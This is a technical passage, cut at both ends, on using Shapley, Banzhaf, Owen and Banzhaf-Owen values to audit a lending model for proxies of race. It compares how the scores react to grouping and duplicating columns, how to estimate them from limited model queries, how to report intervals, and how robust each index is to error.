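| 0.50 for two or more | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 for three or more | 0.10 | 0.188 | 0.938 |
| 0.50 for four or more | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 for all five | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| 0.10 for each flag | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

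The Shapley value is the same in every row because the flags play identical roles and their scores must add up to 0.50. The auditor can therefore learn more about the kind of rule from the Banzhaf value, but a low value can mean that one flag is enough, that all are necessary, or that the feature hardly matters.

### Merging and splitting columns

Suppose the lender combines the postcode and branch flags into one column, which the auditor keeps or removes as a whole. Four columns now carry the effect, so the merged column has a Banzhaf value of 0.50/8 = 0.0625, exactly the sum of the two old values. Its Shapley value is 0.50/4 = 0.125, whereas the two separate flags had 0.20 between them. Further merging gives:

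| Columns carrying the effect | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first merger also doubles the Banzhaf values of the three flags that the lender left alone, which puts them above the missed payment, even though the model's decisions haven't changed. If an auditor ranks single columns by Banzhaf value, the ranking therefore depends partly on how the lender laid out its data.

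Splitting or copying a column has the reverse effect. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) call a score robust to replication if a player and its copies never score more in total than the player did before it was copied. They show that the Shapley value fails this test in games where each added player contributes less as the coalition grows, while making one copy leaves the combined Banzhaf value of the player and its copy unchanged. If the lender duplicates the school flag, the combined Shapley value of the two copies rises from 0.10 to 0.167. Their combined Banzhaf value stays at 0.031, but the Banzhaf values of the other four flags halve.

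Han and colleagues compared the two methods on an example with 20 possible facility sites and 50 customers. A site far from its rivals ranked higher by Banzhaf's method than by Shapley's, while a site with several close neighbours ranked lower. Redundant proxies are like the site with close neighbours, and the missed payment is like the isolated one.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, examine companies that sell training data and could register under several names to earn more. Their basic example also applies to lending. If an application succeeds only with both a high income and a favoured postcode, each feature has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If the postcode is then split into *k* columns that are all necessary, their combined Shapley value rises to *k*/(*k* + 1), while their combined Banzhaf value is *k*/2ᵏ.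 The Banzhaf total is still 1/2 for two columns, but it falls to 3/8 for three and about 0.01 for ten.

Robustness to copying makes Banzhaf attractive for paying data sellers, who want high scores and gain nothing by splitting their data among false names. A lender under audit, however, wants low scores for its proxies. The same property would let the lender lower those scores by spreading a proxy over many columns, so it is no advantage in an audit for proxies.

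### Scoring a whole group

If the auditor merges all five flags into one group, both methods give the group 0.50 and the missed payment 0.05. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) gives the formula for a group's Banzhaf score:

Banzhaf score of group *G* = [1 / 2ⁿ⁻ᵍ] × Σ [*v*(*T* ∪ *G*) − *v*(*T*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, *g* is the number in the group, and *T* runs over the coalitions of features outside the group. The auditor adds the whole group at once, so one member's presence no longer hides another's effect.

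An auditor should score groups of suspected proxies as well as single columns. The single-column scores are still needed because opposite effects can cancel within a group. If the model added 0.50 for the postcode flag and subtracted 0.50 for the school flag, a group of just those two flags would score zero for an applicant with both.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, warn that changing the groups changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. The auditor should compare the flags' 0.50 with the missed payment's score under the same grouping. Naudot and colleagues also point out that a group can score highly because its features matter in combination or because several of them matter separately. They recommend grouping features only when they form a real unit, such as readings from one sensor.

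A group score doesn't show which members are responsible. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for grouped features, first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. With all five flags in one group, it gives the group 0.50 and each flag 0.10. Naudot and colleagues grouped location mismatch, foreign internet address and use of a private network in a fraud model built on synthetic data. The Owen value shifted credit among the individual signals.

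The Owen value can also give identical features different scores. If the auditor groups only the postcode and branch flags, those two get 0.0625 each and the other three get 0.125 each. A badly chosen group could therefore make one proxy look half as important as an identical one.

### Choosing the groups

The auditor can group the inputs whose association with race exceeds some minimum. This method fits the purpose of the audit best, because it collects inputs that carry information about race even if they have little else in common. But the group may also include income or savings, in which case a high group score may come mostly from legitimate use of those inputs. Trying several minimums shows how much the result depends on borderline inputs. The auditor should also test combinations, because two inputs can together reveal a person's race even when neither does alone.

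*One-hot encoding* turns a category such as postcode into yes-or-no columns, one for each value. These columns should always form one group, which also prevents the audit from creating hypothetical applicants with two postcodes.

Many analysts instead add up the columns' separate scores, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) does for race. The sum can differ from the group's score, except for the Banzhaf values of just two columns.

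Hwang and colleagues also found that the choice of racial categories affects the Shapley score of race. They trained models on Virginia census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and tried several ways of combining the categories. Reducing race to one category versus all others lowered its average Shapley score in every case. They retrained the model each time, so part of the drop may reflect less actual use of race, because a model cannot directly use distinctions missing from its inputs. They report that importance shifted from race to other features, which is a reason to rescore possible proxies after any such change.

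**Clustering.** The auditor can also use an algorithm to group similar inputs. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the lender Discover, describes grouping features by a measure of dependence and then either scoring whole groups or using an Owen-type value. This requires no data on race, but it can put proxies for race in different groups, because they need not be very similar to each other. Two inputs that each have a correlation of 0.5 with race, and are otherwise unrelated, have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other.

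Burnat and Davidson found a related limit in payments to data sellers. Copying and near-copying raised a seller's Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest amount, and scoring clusters of similar examples lowered it to 0.96 times. But similarity cannot link the accounts of a seller who divides data into parts that don't resemble each other. Clustering would likewise group five copies of a postcode but might not group the digits of a postcode that the lender had stored in separate columns. The lender's documentation of where each column came from would help link them.

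Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, find that the effectiveness of Owen values also depends critically on how the analyst defines the groups, and that common ways of dividing up images break consistency requirements. An auditor should fix the groups before seeing any scores, because otherwise it is easy to choose the grouping that gives the expected answer.

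### The Banzhaf-Owen measure

The measure that Davila-Pena and colleagues propose for dependent features is based on the Banzhaf-Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1981. To score a feature, the auditor switches every other group on or off as a whole, but switches the members of the feature's own group one at a time:

Banzhaf-Owen value of *i* = Σ [1 / 2ᵏ⁻¹] × [1 / 2ᵍ⁻¹] × [*v*(*W* ∪ *R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*W* ∪ *R*)]

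Here *k* is the number of groups and *g* is the number of features in *i*'s group. *W* ranges over sets of the other groups, each included whole, and *R* ranges over sets of the other features in *i*'s group.

Grouping the flags does not solve the problem of redundant proxies. If all five flags form one group, each still matters only when the other four are absent, so its score stays at 0.031. One of the measure's axioms requires a feature's score to stay the same when another feature is removed from its group. Grouping does affect the scores of features outside the group. If only the postcode and branch flags form a group, they keep their scores of 0.031, while the scores of the other three flags each rise to 0.0625.

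Grouping can also reduce a proxy's score to zero. Davila-Pena and colleagues work through a vote with weights of 4, 3, 1 and 1 and a pass mark of 6. In lending terms, income could be worth four points, savings three, and postcode and time in the job one each. Without groups, the postcode scores 0.125. With income and savings in one group, it scores zero, because grouping leaves only applicants with both, who pass anyway, and applicants with neither, who always fail. That zero is correct only if no applicant has a high income, no savings and a long time in the job, since such an applicant has five points and needs the postcode point to pass.

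When applied to records, the measure extends Datta and colleagues' count of matched pairs. To score a feature, it keeps only the records in which the features in each of the other groups follow the expected pattern, such as all being yes or all being no. The researchers tested it on 17,565 records of people in American car crashes, using classifiers that predicted deaths from ten yes-or-no features. They compared no grouping, groups chosen by hand and groups from a clustering algorithm.

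For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the score for sex was 0.035 without groups, zero with the hand-made groups and 0.001 with the clusters. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, the corresponding scores were 0.79, 1.64 and 0.49. Grouping can raise or lower the score of a protected feature, and a zero may only mean that the remaining records contained no matched pair with different predictions. On the full data, every feature scored zero for one classifier because it predicted that everyone would survive. Zero is the right score for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, though the researchers call such results inconclusive.

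Their second test used data on which bands people listened to on Spotify. For the 15 most popular bands, they compared the scores from grouping bands by decade with those from grouping them by clustering. With random forests, the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.75 for five bands but negative for seven. An auditor who reports Banzhaf-Owen scores should therefore report them for more than one reasonable grouping.

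### Interaction scores

Single Banzhaf values cannot distinguish flags that are each enough from flags that are all necessary, but scores for pairs can. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, recommend the *Banzhaf interaction index*. For features *i* and *j* and a coalition *T* without them, the auditor calculates

*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*T*)

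and averages it over all such coalitions with equal weight. The result is the extra effect of having both features, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

If any one flag is enough to add the full 0.50, two flags interact only when the other three are absent. Their interaction is then 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0 = −0.50. This occurs in one coalition in eight, so the index is −0.0625. The index is +0.0625 if all five flags are necessary, and zero if each flag adds 0.10. The interaction between any flag and the missed payment is also zero. Negative interactions between every pair in a set of features are therefore a sign of redundancy in the model, but not of a link with race. For example, in the lender's original rule, postcode and time in the job have an interaction of −0.5 because either can complete an application with a high income.

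Patel and colleagues tested the index on a small decision tree trained on the adult census data. For one married 32-year-old with a capital gain of $6,021, the tree's predicted probability of a high income was 0.15 with both marital status and capital gain set to their baseline values. Restoring marital status alone raised it to 0.67, restoring capital gain alone left it at 0.15, and restoring both raised it to 1.00. The joint effect was thus 0.33 larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Marital status is a proxy for sex in these data, and its single score would not show that its effect depends on capital gains.

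They also merged two columns that recorded the same education level, one in words and one as a number. In one case, the two columns had Shapley-based interactions of −0.068 and 0.050 with marital status, which add up to −0.018, but the merged column had −0.077. The Banzhaf interactions added up exactly to the merged column's. An axiom the Banzhaf index satisfies guarantees this, so the test illustrates the difference but isn't separate evidence for it. The researchers also chose which cases to display.

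Interactions also shrink as the number of redundant proxies grows. For *m* proxies that jointly carry an effect *a*, each pair has an interaction of −*a*/2ᵐ⁻². With ten flags instead of five, each interaction is about −0.002, which an auditor could easily dismiss, but the score for the whole group is still 0.50.

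## Estimating the scores from a limited number of model queries

Each feature's score depends on every coalition value, so exact scores for a model with *n* features require all 2ⁿ values. For 20 features, that is 1,048,576 values. With marginal draws, each value is an average over sampled applicants. At 100 applicants per value, scoring one decision takes about 105 million model runs, or 29 hours at a thousand runs a second. Each extra feature doubles the time. Auditors therefore usually estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions, and researchers measure the work in *queries*, where one query obtains one coalition value.

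### Sampling coalitions and orderings

To estimate the Banzhaf value of the postcode, the auditor flips a coin for each of the other features to decide whether to keep it, queries the model on the resulting coalition with and without the postcode, and records the difference, which is the postcode's marginal contribution. The estimate is the average difference over many repetitions. Each pair of queries measures the marginal contribution of only one feature, so measuring it once for each of 20 features takes 40 queries.

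For the Shapley value, the auditor shuffles the features, starts with none of them kept, and restores them one at a time in the shuffled order, querying the model at each step. The change at each step is the marginal contribution of the feature just restored. One ordering of 20 features takes 21 queries and gives a contribution for all 20, so with these basic methods Shapley sampling needs about half as many queries per contribution as Banzhaf sampling.

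Under marginal draws, both methods give a score of exactly zero to a feature that the model ignores, if the auditor fills in absent values from the same sampled applicants in both queries. A single nonzero difference between the two outputs therefore proves that the model uses the feature, so these methods are well suited to testing for direct use of race.

### Reusing every coalition

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, found a way to use each query for every feature at once. They wanted to score training examples rather than features, but the arithmetic is the same. The auditor draws coalitions by flipping a coin for every feature, queries each coalition once, and calculates

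estimate for *i* = (average value of the coalitions with *i*) − (average value of the coalitions without *i*)

This is called *maximum sample reuse* (MSR). It works because the coin flips are independent, so every other feature is as likely to appear in coalitions with the postcode as in coalitions without it. On average, the two groups therefore differ only in the postcode.

This doesn't work with Shapley's weights, because in Owen's form every feature joins with the same randomly drawn probability *p*. A coalition that contains one feature probably came from a high *p*, so it tends to contain the others too. Suppose income adds 0.30 to a model's output and the model ignores the applicant's school. Income would be present in two-thirds of the coalitions with the school and one-third of those without it, so the difference in averages would give the school a score of 0.10.

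Wang and Jia prove that no other way of drawing coalitions makes the plain difference work for the Shapley value. They describe the estimator as unique to Banzhaf among the semivalues then used to value data, but it also works for weighted Banzhaf values, in which each feature joins a coalition independently with a fixed probability other than one half. A Shapley estimator can still reuse every coalition if it multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the coalition's size, but Wang and Jia warn that these weights make the calculation numerically unstable when there are many features.

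To keep every feature's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, MSR needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(*n*/δ) queries, and the simple Banzhaf method needs *n* times as many. If the auditor instead limits the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors), MSR needs on the order of (*n*/ε²) log(*n*/δ) queries and the simple method needs on the order of (*n*²/ε²) log(*n*/δ). Wang and Jia also prove that any Banzhaf estimator needs at least about 1/ε queries to limit every feature's error to ε.

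MSR's drawback is that the other features add noise to each estimate. In the earlier example, having at least one of five flags added 0.50 to a risk score, and a missed payment added 0.05. The simple method finds the missed payment's score exactly from two queries, because the missed payment always contributes 0.05. After 1,000 queries, MSR still has a standard error of 0.0055 for the missed payment, because the proportion of coalitions with no flags differs by chance between those that include the missed payment and those that don't. MSR does better for a single flag. Its standard error is 0.0056, compared with 0.013 for the simple method if it divides the 1,000 queries equally among the six features.

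### Fitting a regression

Regression can remove some of this noise by adjusting for chance differences in the other features. The Shapley values are the solution to a weighted linear regression on all the coalitions, constrained so that the scores add up to the total change. Kernel SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, solves the same regression on a sample of coalitions.

*Kernel Banzhaf* estimates Banzhaf values from sampled coalitions with a simpler regression. Each sampled coalition becomes a row with +½ for every feature it contains and −½ for every feature it lacks, and the auditor fits the coalition values to these rows by ordinary least squares. With all 2ⁿ rows, the columns are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is the difference between the average values with and without that feature, which is the Banzhaf value. With a sample, the columns are slightly correlated by chance, and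 the regression corrects for these correlations. The method also queries the complement of every coalition it draws, so each feature is present in exactly half of the rows.

The tests used eight datasets and tree models whose exact Banzhaf values could be computed. Each method had 20 queries per feature. The table gives the median error over 50 runs, measured as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true scores.

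| Dataset | Features | Simple sampling | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.0001 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
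| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

MSR did worse than simple sampling on every dataset, although Wang and Jia had found that it converged faster. Their tests scored training examples, and their comparison with Shapley estimators measured how much the ranking changed as they added samples, not how close it was to the true ranking.

The errors in the MSR column may also explain why regression did so well. If the features' effects add up, MSR's expected error with *m* queries is (*n* − 1)/*m*, or just under 0.05 at 20 queries per feature. The observed errors are close to that, so these models were probably nearly additive. A linear regression recovers an additive model exactly. Redundant proxies, however, are far from additive. In the five-flag example, the flags' separate effects account for only 16% of the variation that the flags cause in the coalition values, so a linear regression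 removes little of the noise.

An error of 0.0006 corresponds to a total error of about 2.4% of the combined size of the scores. This is small for the scores as a whole but can be large for a minor proxy. If one feature scores 0.3 and dominates the rest, the total error is about 0.007, which is seven times the score of a proxy that scores 0.001.

### Newer estimators for both indices

Methods from the past two years have removed most of Banzhaf's advantage in the number of queries. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with sample reuse. They fit a simple model to the sampled coalition values, compute that model's scores exactly, and use sample reuse only to estimate the correction for that model's errors. The method works for any semivalue. With 40 queries per feature on datasets with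 at least 30 features, the mean error of the linear version was 0.00032 for Shapley and 0.00015 for Banzhaf. With decision trees, the errors fell to 0.00009 and 0.00006.

The tree version suits redundant proxies because a small tree can represent the rule "any of these five flags" exactly. But it can learn that rule only if the sample includes coalitions with none of the flags, which make up one in 32 coalitions when there are five flags and one in 2,048 when there are eleven. The tree version also did worse than Kernel SHAP when there were very few queries.

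Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that on the order of (*n*/ε²) log(1/δ) queries are enough to limit the total error for all the commonly used semivalues, including Shapley and Banzhaf. Their estimator subtracts the average coalition value before weighting, because a constant shared by all coalitions adds noise but no information. Working out the constants in their bound gives 4 for Banzhaf and, for Shapley, 6.2 with 20 features, rising towards 9.9 as features are added. The number of queries guaranteed to be enough is therefore about 1.5 to 2.5 times as large for Shapley as for Banzhaf, whereas Wang and Jia's comparison of Banzhaf methods involved a factor of *n*.

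Li and colleagues also explain that querying complements always reduces the error if the coalition values never change sign, as with chances of approval. It can increase the error if the values may be positive or negative, as with a signed disparity between two groups.

### Exact scores for tree models

An auditor can compute exact scores for a model made of decision trees without sampling, provided that the branch-count replacement rule is acceptable. For *T* trees with up to *L* leaves and depth *D*, Karczmarz and colleagues compute Banzhaf values in time O(*TL* + *n*), which grows in proportion to the total number of leaves plus the number of features. Their Shapley algorithm takes O(*TLD* + *n*), and the earlier standard, TreeSHAP, took O(*TLD*² + *n*). Their Shapley algorithm has an extra factor of *D* because Shapley's weights depend on coalition size. It keeps a separate running total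 for every size at each point in the tree, while the Banzhaf algorithm keeps only one number.

Karczmarz and colleagues also found that rounding errors could distort the Shapley values. They built lopsided trees in which only one feature mattered, so they knew the correct values. At a depth of about 50, the errors swamped the Shapley values, while those in the Banzhaf values were negligible. Real models had the problem at much smaller depths. On a health dataset, with trees four levels deep, two implementations of the Shapley value put the ten most important features in different orders. An auditor's ranking of a proxy could therefore depend on the software.

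Later software has largely fixed this. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) traces the fault to TreeSHAP's use of very large intermediate numbers that nearly cancel, leaving mostly rounding error. Its replacement method uses Owen's formula, in which the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all *p*. The method computes the weighted Banzhaf value at eight fixed values of *p* and combines the results. The result is exact when no path through a tree involves more than 16 different features. In the paper's tests, the error stayed negligible on deeper trees, whereas TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

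In practice, the new method's running time also doesn't depend on tree depth, which removes most of Banzhaf's speed advantage. For 1,000 people in the adult data and a model with 1,000 trees, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 7.8 for TreeSHAP. *XGBoost*, a widely used library for tree models, adopted the method in version 3.3.0 (XGBoost, 2026). The popular shap package uses XGBoost to do this calculation for XGBoost models, so it is faster too.

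Older versions and other libraries may still have the problem, and faster algorithms are not necessarily more accurate. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that Linear TreeShap, a fast method from 2022, can have errors up to 10¹⁵ times those of the paper's own stable version. An auditor should record the software version and check that the Shapley values add up to the gap they are meant to explain. This check does not work for Banzhaf values, but the auditor can compare two implementations. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes one algorithm that computes both indices, although Wettenstein and colleagues consider its preparatory step impractical for deep trees.

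### How many samples a small score needs

For other models, the auditor has to decide how many samples to take. A marginal contribution to a chance of approval lies between −1 and 1. For an average of *m* independent numbers in that range, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−*m*ε²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *m* = (2/ε²) ln 40. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 73,800 sampled contributions per feature.

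If a proxy's true Banzhaf value is 0.001, this sample guarantees only that the estimate will fall between −0.009 and 0.011. The error interval around that estimate would almost certainly include zero, so the auditor could not distinguish the proxy from a feature with no average effect. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples, about 7.4 million, and reducing it to 0.0005 takes 29.5 million.

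Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread, however, and the auditor can often do much better by looking at the individual contributions. For example, the favoured postcode in the eleven-requirement model decides the outcome in one coalition in 1,024. With about 3,070 sampled pairs, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, which would prove that the model uses the postcode. With 73,800 pairs, the auditor would expect about 72 such cases. An exact binomial interval for 72 cases runs from 0.0008 to 0.0012, which is narrow enough to report. If the auditor saw none, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the postcode's pivotality is below 0.00005.

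Sampling orderings would find this postcode much sooner. The postcode decides the outcome in one ordering in eleven, so sampling 32 orderings gives a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. That takes 64 queries if the auditor queries only the coalitions just before and just after the postcode joins, compared with more than 6,000 for Banzhaf sampling. The same holds for eleven redundant proxies, any one of which is enough. So although estimating a Banzhaf value may take fewer queries than estimating a Shapley value to the same absolute error, finding proxies like these takes fewer queries when the auditor samples orderings.

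A score of 0.001 can also come from large opposite effects. If a feature raises the output by 1 in just over half of the coalitions and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its contributions are as spread out as Hoeffding's inequality allows, and the signed score will be hard to distinguish from zero. Pivotality would still reveal the feature's influence immediately, because the feature changes the output in every coalition.

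### Reporting intervals for many features

If an auditor computes independent 95% intervals for 20 features, the chance that at least one misses its true score is 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% equally among the features, so each gets a 99.75% interval. This raises the Hoeffding sample by 81%, from 73,800 to about 133,700 per feature. The number of queries needed to keep all the errors within 0.01 depends heavily on the method.

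| Method | Queries for 20 features | Queries for 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Banzhaf sampling | 5.3 million | 8.5 million |
| Shapley orderings | 2.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Banzhaf with MSR | 0.13 million | 0.14 million |
| All coalitions | 1.05 million | 1,074 million |

These are worst-case guarantees for coalition values between 0 and 1. With 20 features, computing every coalition value takes fewer model queries than either of the basic sampling methods and leaves no sampling error.

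The auditor should report each score with its interval, the number of queries and the estimator. For the basic methods, the auditor can compute the interval directly from the recorded contributions. For MSR and regression, the auditor can divide the queries into 20 independent batches, estimate the scores separately in each, and compute the interval from the spread of the results. Regression estimates can also be biased, and the spread does not show a bias that all the batches share. Witter and colleagues avoid this bias by fitting their model on nine-tenths of the coalitions, correcting it on the remaining tenth, and rotating until every tenth has been used for correction.

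These intervals cover only the variation from the choice of coalitions. If the values used for absent features come from a small sample of applicants, the auditor should also repeat the calculation with resampled applicants and include that variation. Testing the code on artificial rules with known scores is also worthwhile. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) tests on sums of many random rules, each of which requires a particular set of at least three features.

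For MSR and regression, the correction for multiple features also helps prevent an auditor from wrongly reporting that the classifier uses a feature it ignores, because these methods can give such a feature a nonzero estimate by chance. An auditor testing which features have nonzero scores can use Holm's method, which flags at least as many features as Bonferroni's for the same overall error rate. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The count of p-values should include those for every group of features and every subgroup of applicants that the auditor tests.

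The auditor should choose the largest acceptable score before the audit and clear a feature on that measure only if its whole corrected interval lies within that limit in both directions. An interval that crosses the limit is inconclusive, even if it includes zero, and the auditor needs more queries.

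## Whether Banzhaf scores are more robust to error

An auditor who queries every coalition has no sampling error, but the ranking can still be wrong if the coalition values contain errors. The main argument for choosing Banzhaf over Shapley is that Banzhaf rankings withstand such errors better. This argument comes from Wang and Jia. In their game, the players are training examples rather than features, and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained on those examples alone. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so two models trained on the same coalition usually differ in accuracy, and those differences can change which examples look valuable.

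### The safety margin

Wang and Jia ask how large an error has to be before it reverses the order of two players. Even a tiny error can reverse a near tie, so they consider only pairs that differ clearly. Player *i* must beat player *j* by at least *t* at every coalition size. That is, for each size, the average of

*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*})

over the coalitions *S* of that size without either player must be at least *t*. They define the total error as the square root of the summed squared errors in all 2ⁿ coalition values. A semivalue's *safety margin* is the smallest total error that can reverse the order of such a pair.

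Their theorem gives Banzhaf a margin of *t*√(2ⁿ⁻²), the largest of any semivalue. Shapley's margin is *t*(*n* − 1)/√*C*, where *C* is the sum, over every coalition size from 0 to *n* − 2, of 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size that the other *n* − 2 players can form. Leave-one-out, which scores a player by the loss in value when only that player leaves the full set, has a margin of *t*.

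| Players | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8*t* | 2.4*t* | *t* |
| 10 | 16*t* | 5.8*t* | *t* |
| 20 | 512*t* | 13*t* | *t* |

The proof omits a factor of two, so all these margins are too large by a factor of √2. Suppose there are two players and one is worth *t* more than the other on its own. Lowering the higher value by *t*/2 and raising the lower by *t*/2 makes the players tie under leave-one-out, and the total error is *t*/√2 rather than *t*. The corrected margins for ten players are about 11*t*, 4.1*t* and 0.7*t*. The ratios between the methods stay the same, so Banzhaf still comes first.

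The idea behind the proof is simple. If a semivalue gives each coalition of size *s* the weight *w*ₛ, then

score of *i* − score of *j* = Σ (*w*ₛ + *w*ₛ₊₁) × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*})]

where *S* runs over the coalitions without either player. An error of a given total size does the most damage when it falls on the coalitions with the largest weights. With ten players, there are 256 such coalitions. Shapley's method gives the smallest and the largest of them a ninth of the total weight each, while Banzhaf's gives every one 1/256. Equal weights leave no coalition in which an error is especially harmful, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that no other weights do better. A method that alternated between two weights for odd and even sizes would do equally well, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to treat odd and even coalitions differently.

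The margin describes the worst possible error, but it is also informative about random errors. Suppose there are ten players, each coalition's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2*t*, and two of the players differ by exactly *t* at every coalition size. The errors then reverse the order of those two players in 36% of cases under leave-one-out, in 2% under Shapley and practically never under Banzhaf.

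### Tests on noisy training

Wang and Jia tested this on 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, after giving 10% of them wrong labels. They sampled 50,000 coalitions and trained five networks on each with different random seeds, which gave five rankings of the images for each method. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

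Wang and Jia acknowledge that part of this gap comes from the estimators. They estimated Shapley values from random orderings, and 50,000 coalitions are enough for only about 25 orderings of 2,000 images. Each Shapley score averages about 25 noisy differences, whereas maximum sample reuse uses all 50,000 coalition values for every Banzhaf score. They also ran a fairer comparison with ten artificial examples, for which they could compute every score exactly and add noise to the coalition values. Banzhaf's ranking was again the most stable.

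A stable ranking is only useful if it puts the right examples at the bottom. In another experiment, Wang and Jia changed 10% of the labels in each of 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of the examples as mislabelled. They report an F1 score, which is 1 if the method flags exactly the mislabelled examples and would be about 0.1 for random guessing. Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight datasets, worse on four and the same on one. The table shows the four datasets where Shapley did better and the two where Banzhaf had its largest leads.

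| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CPU | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Click | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf as having the best overall performance, and it did win more often, but Shapley's average over the 13 datasets is slightly higher, at 0.35 against 0.33. Even with noisy training, Banzhaf, the more stable method, was not reliably better at finding what the researchers had planted.

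### Where the errors in an audit come from

An auditor usually examines a finished model without retraining it, and most models return the same output for the same input, so the noise in Wang and Jia's experiments does not arise. It would arise if the auditor retrained the model to handle absent features, but retraining does not suit an audit of one finished model.

With marginal draws, each coalition value still has sampling error because it is an average over sampled applicants. If the auditor draws 100 new applicants for every coalition, the errors in the approval rates are independent, and each can have a standard deviation of up to 0.05. If it is 0.05 for all 1,024 coalitions of ten features, the resulting error in a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.003 for Banzhaf and 0.011 for Shapley. Banzhaf's advantage carries over from training examples to features because the arithmetic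 is the same.

But the auditor can get much of the same benefit without changing the index by using the same sampled applicants for every coalition. The errors are then similar across coalitions and largely cancel when the auditor subtracts one value from another. A language model that answers the same question differently each time adds new noise, but the auditor can reduce this noise by averaging several answers.

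Some errors are deliberate, since developers can build models that hide their reliance on sensitive features from scores of this kind.

### Features that win at some sizes and lose at others

The theorem's other condition, that one player must contribute more than the other at every coalition size, is harder to satisfy in an audit. Even the lender's original points score doesn't meet it. Neither a high income nor a favoured postcode is enough for approval alone, so the two tie when no other feature is present. Income contributes more only when the applicant has also been in the job for a long time. The smallest gap, *t*, is therefore zero, and so is the margin that the theorem guarantees.

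Redundant proxies violate the condition more seriously, because the order of the features reverses. In the model that adds 0.50 to the risk score if any of several flags is present and 0.05 for a missed payment, a flag adds 0.45 more than the missed payment when no other flag is present, but 0.05 less when one is. No positive *t* satisfies the condition for this pair, whichever feature is ranked higher.

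The theorem's reasoning still gives the exact error needed to reverse the ranking in a particular case, which is the gap between the two scores divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The results below are for this model, with the missing factor of two restored.

| Number of flags | Banzhaf ranks each flag | Total error that reverses this | Shapley ranks each flag | Total error that reverses this |
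|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above the missed payment | 0.025 | above the missed payment | 0.130 |
| 5 | below the missed payment | 0.053 | above the missed payment | 0.108 |
| 8 | below the missed payment | 0.369 | above the missed payment | 0.045 |

With four or five flags, Shapley's ranking is more robust, although an auditor might expect the opposite from the theorem. With eight, Banzhaf's ranking can withstand about eight times as much error as Shapley's, but it places every proxy below a feature with a tenth of the proxies' joint effect. Repeating the audit would produce the same ranking and make the auditor more confident in it. Here the auditor has to choose between robustness to noise and the ability to find a proxy.

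### Comparing the methods on features

Lin and colleagues study feature scores for individual predictions, which is closer to an audit. They treat each method as a matrix of weights that turns a list of coalition values into a list of scores. How much an error in the coalition values can change the scores depends on how they measure the error.

One measure is Wang and Jia's total error. The table shows how far the whole list of scores can move per unit of this error, with the movement also measured as the square root of the summed squares.

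| Method | Largest movement with *n* features | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/√(2ⁿ⁻²) | 0.06 |
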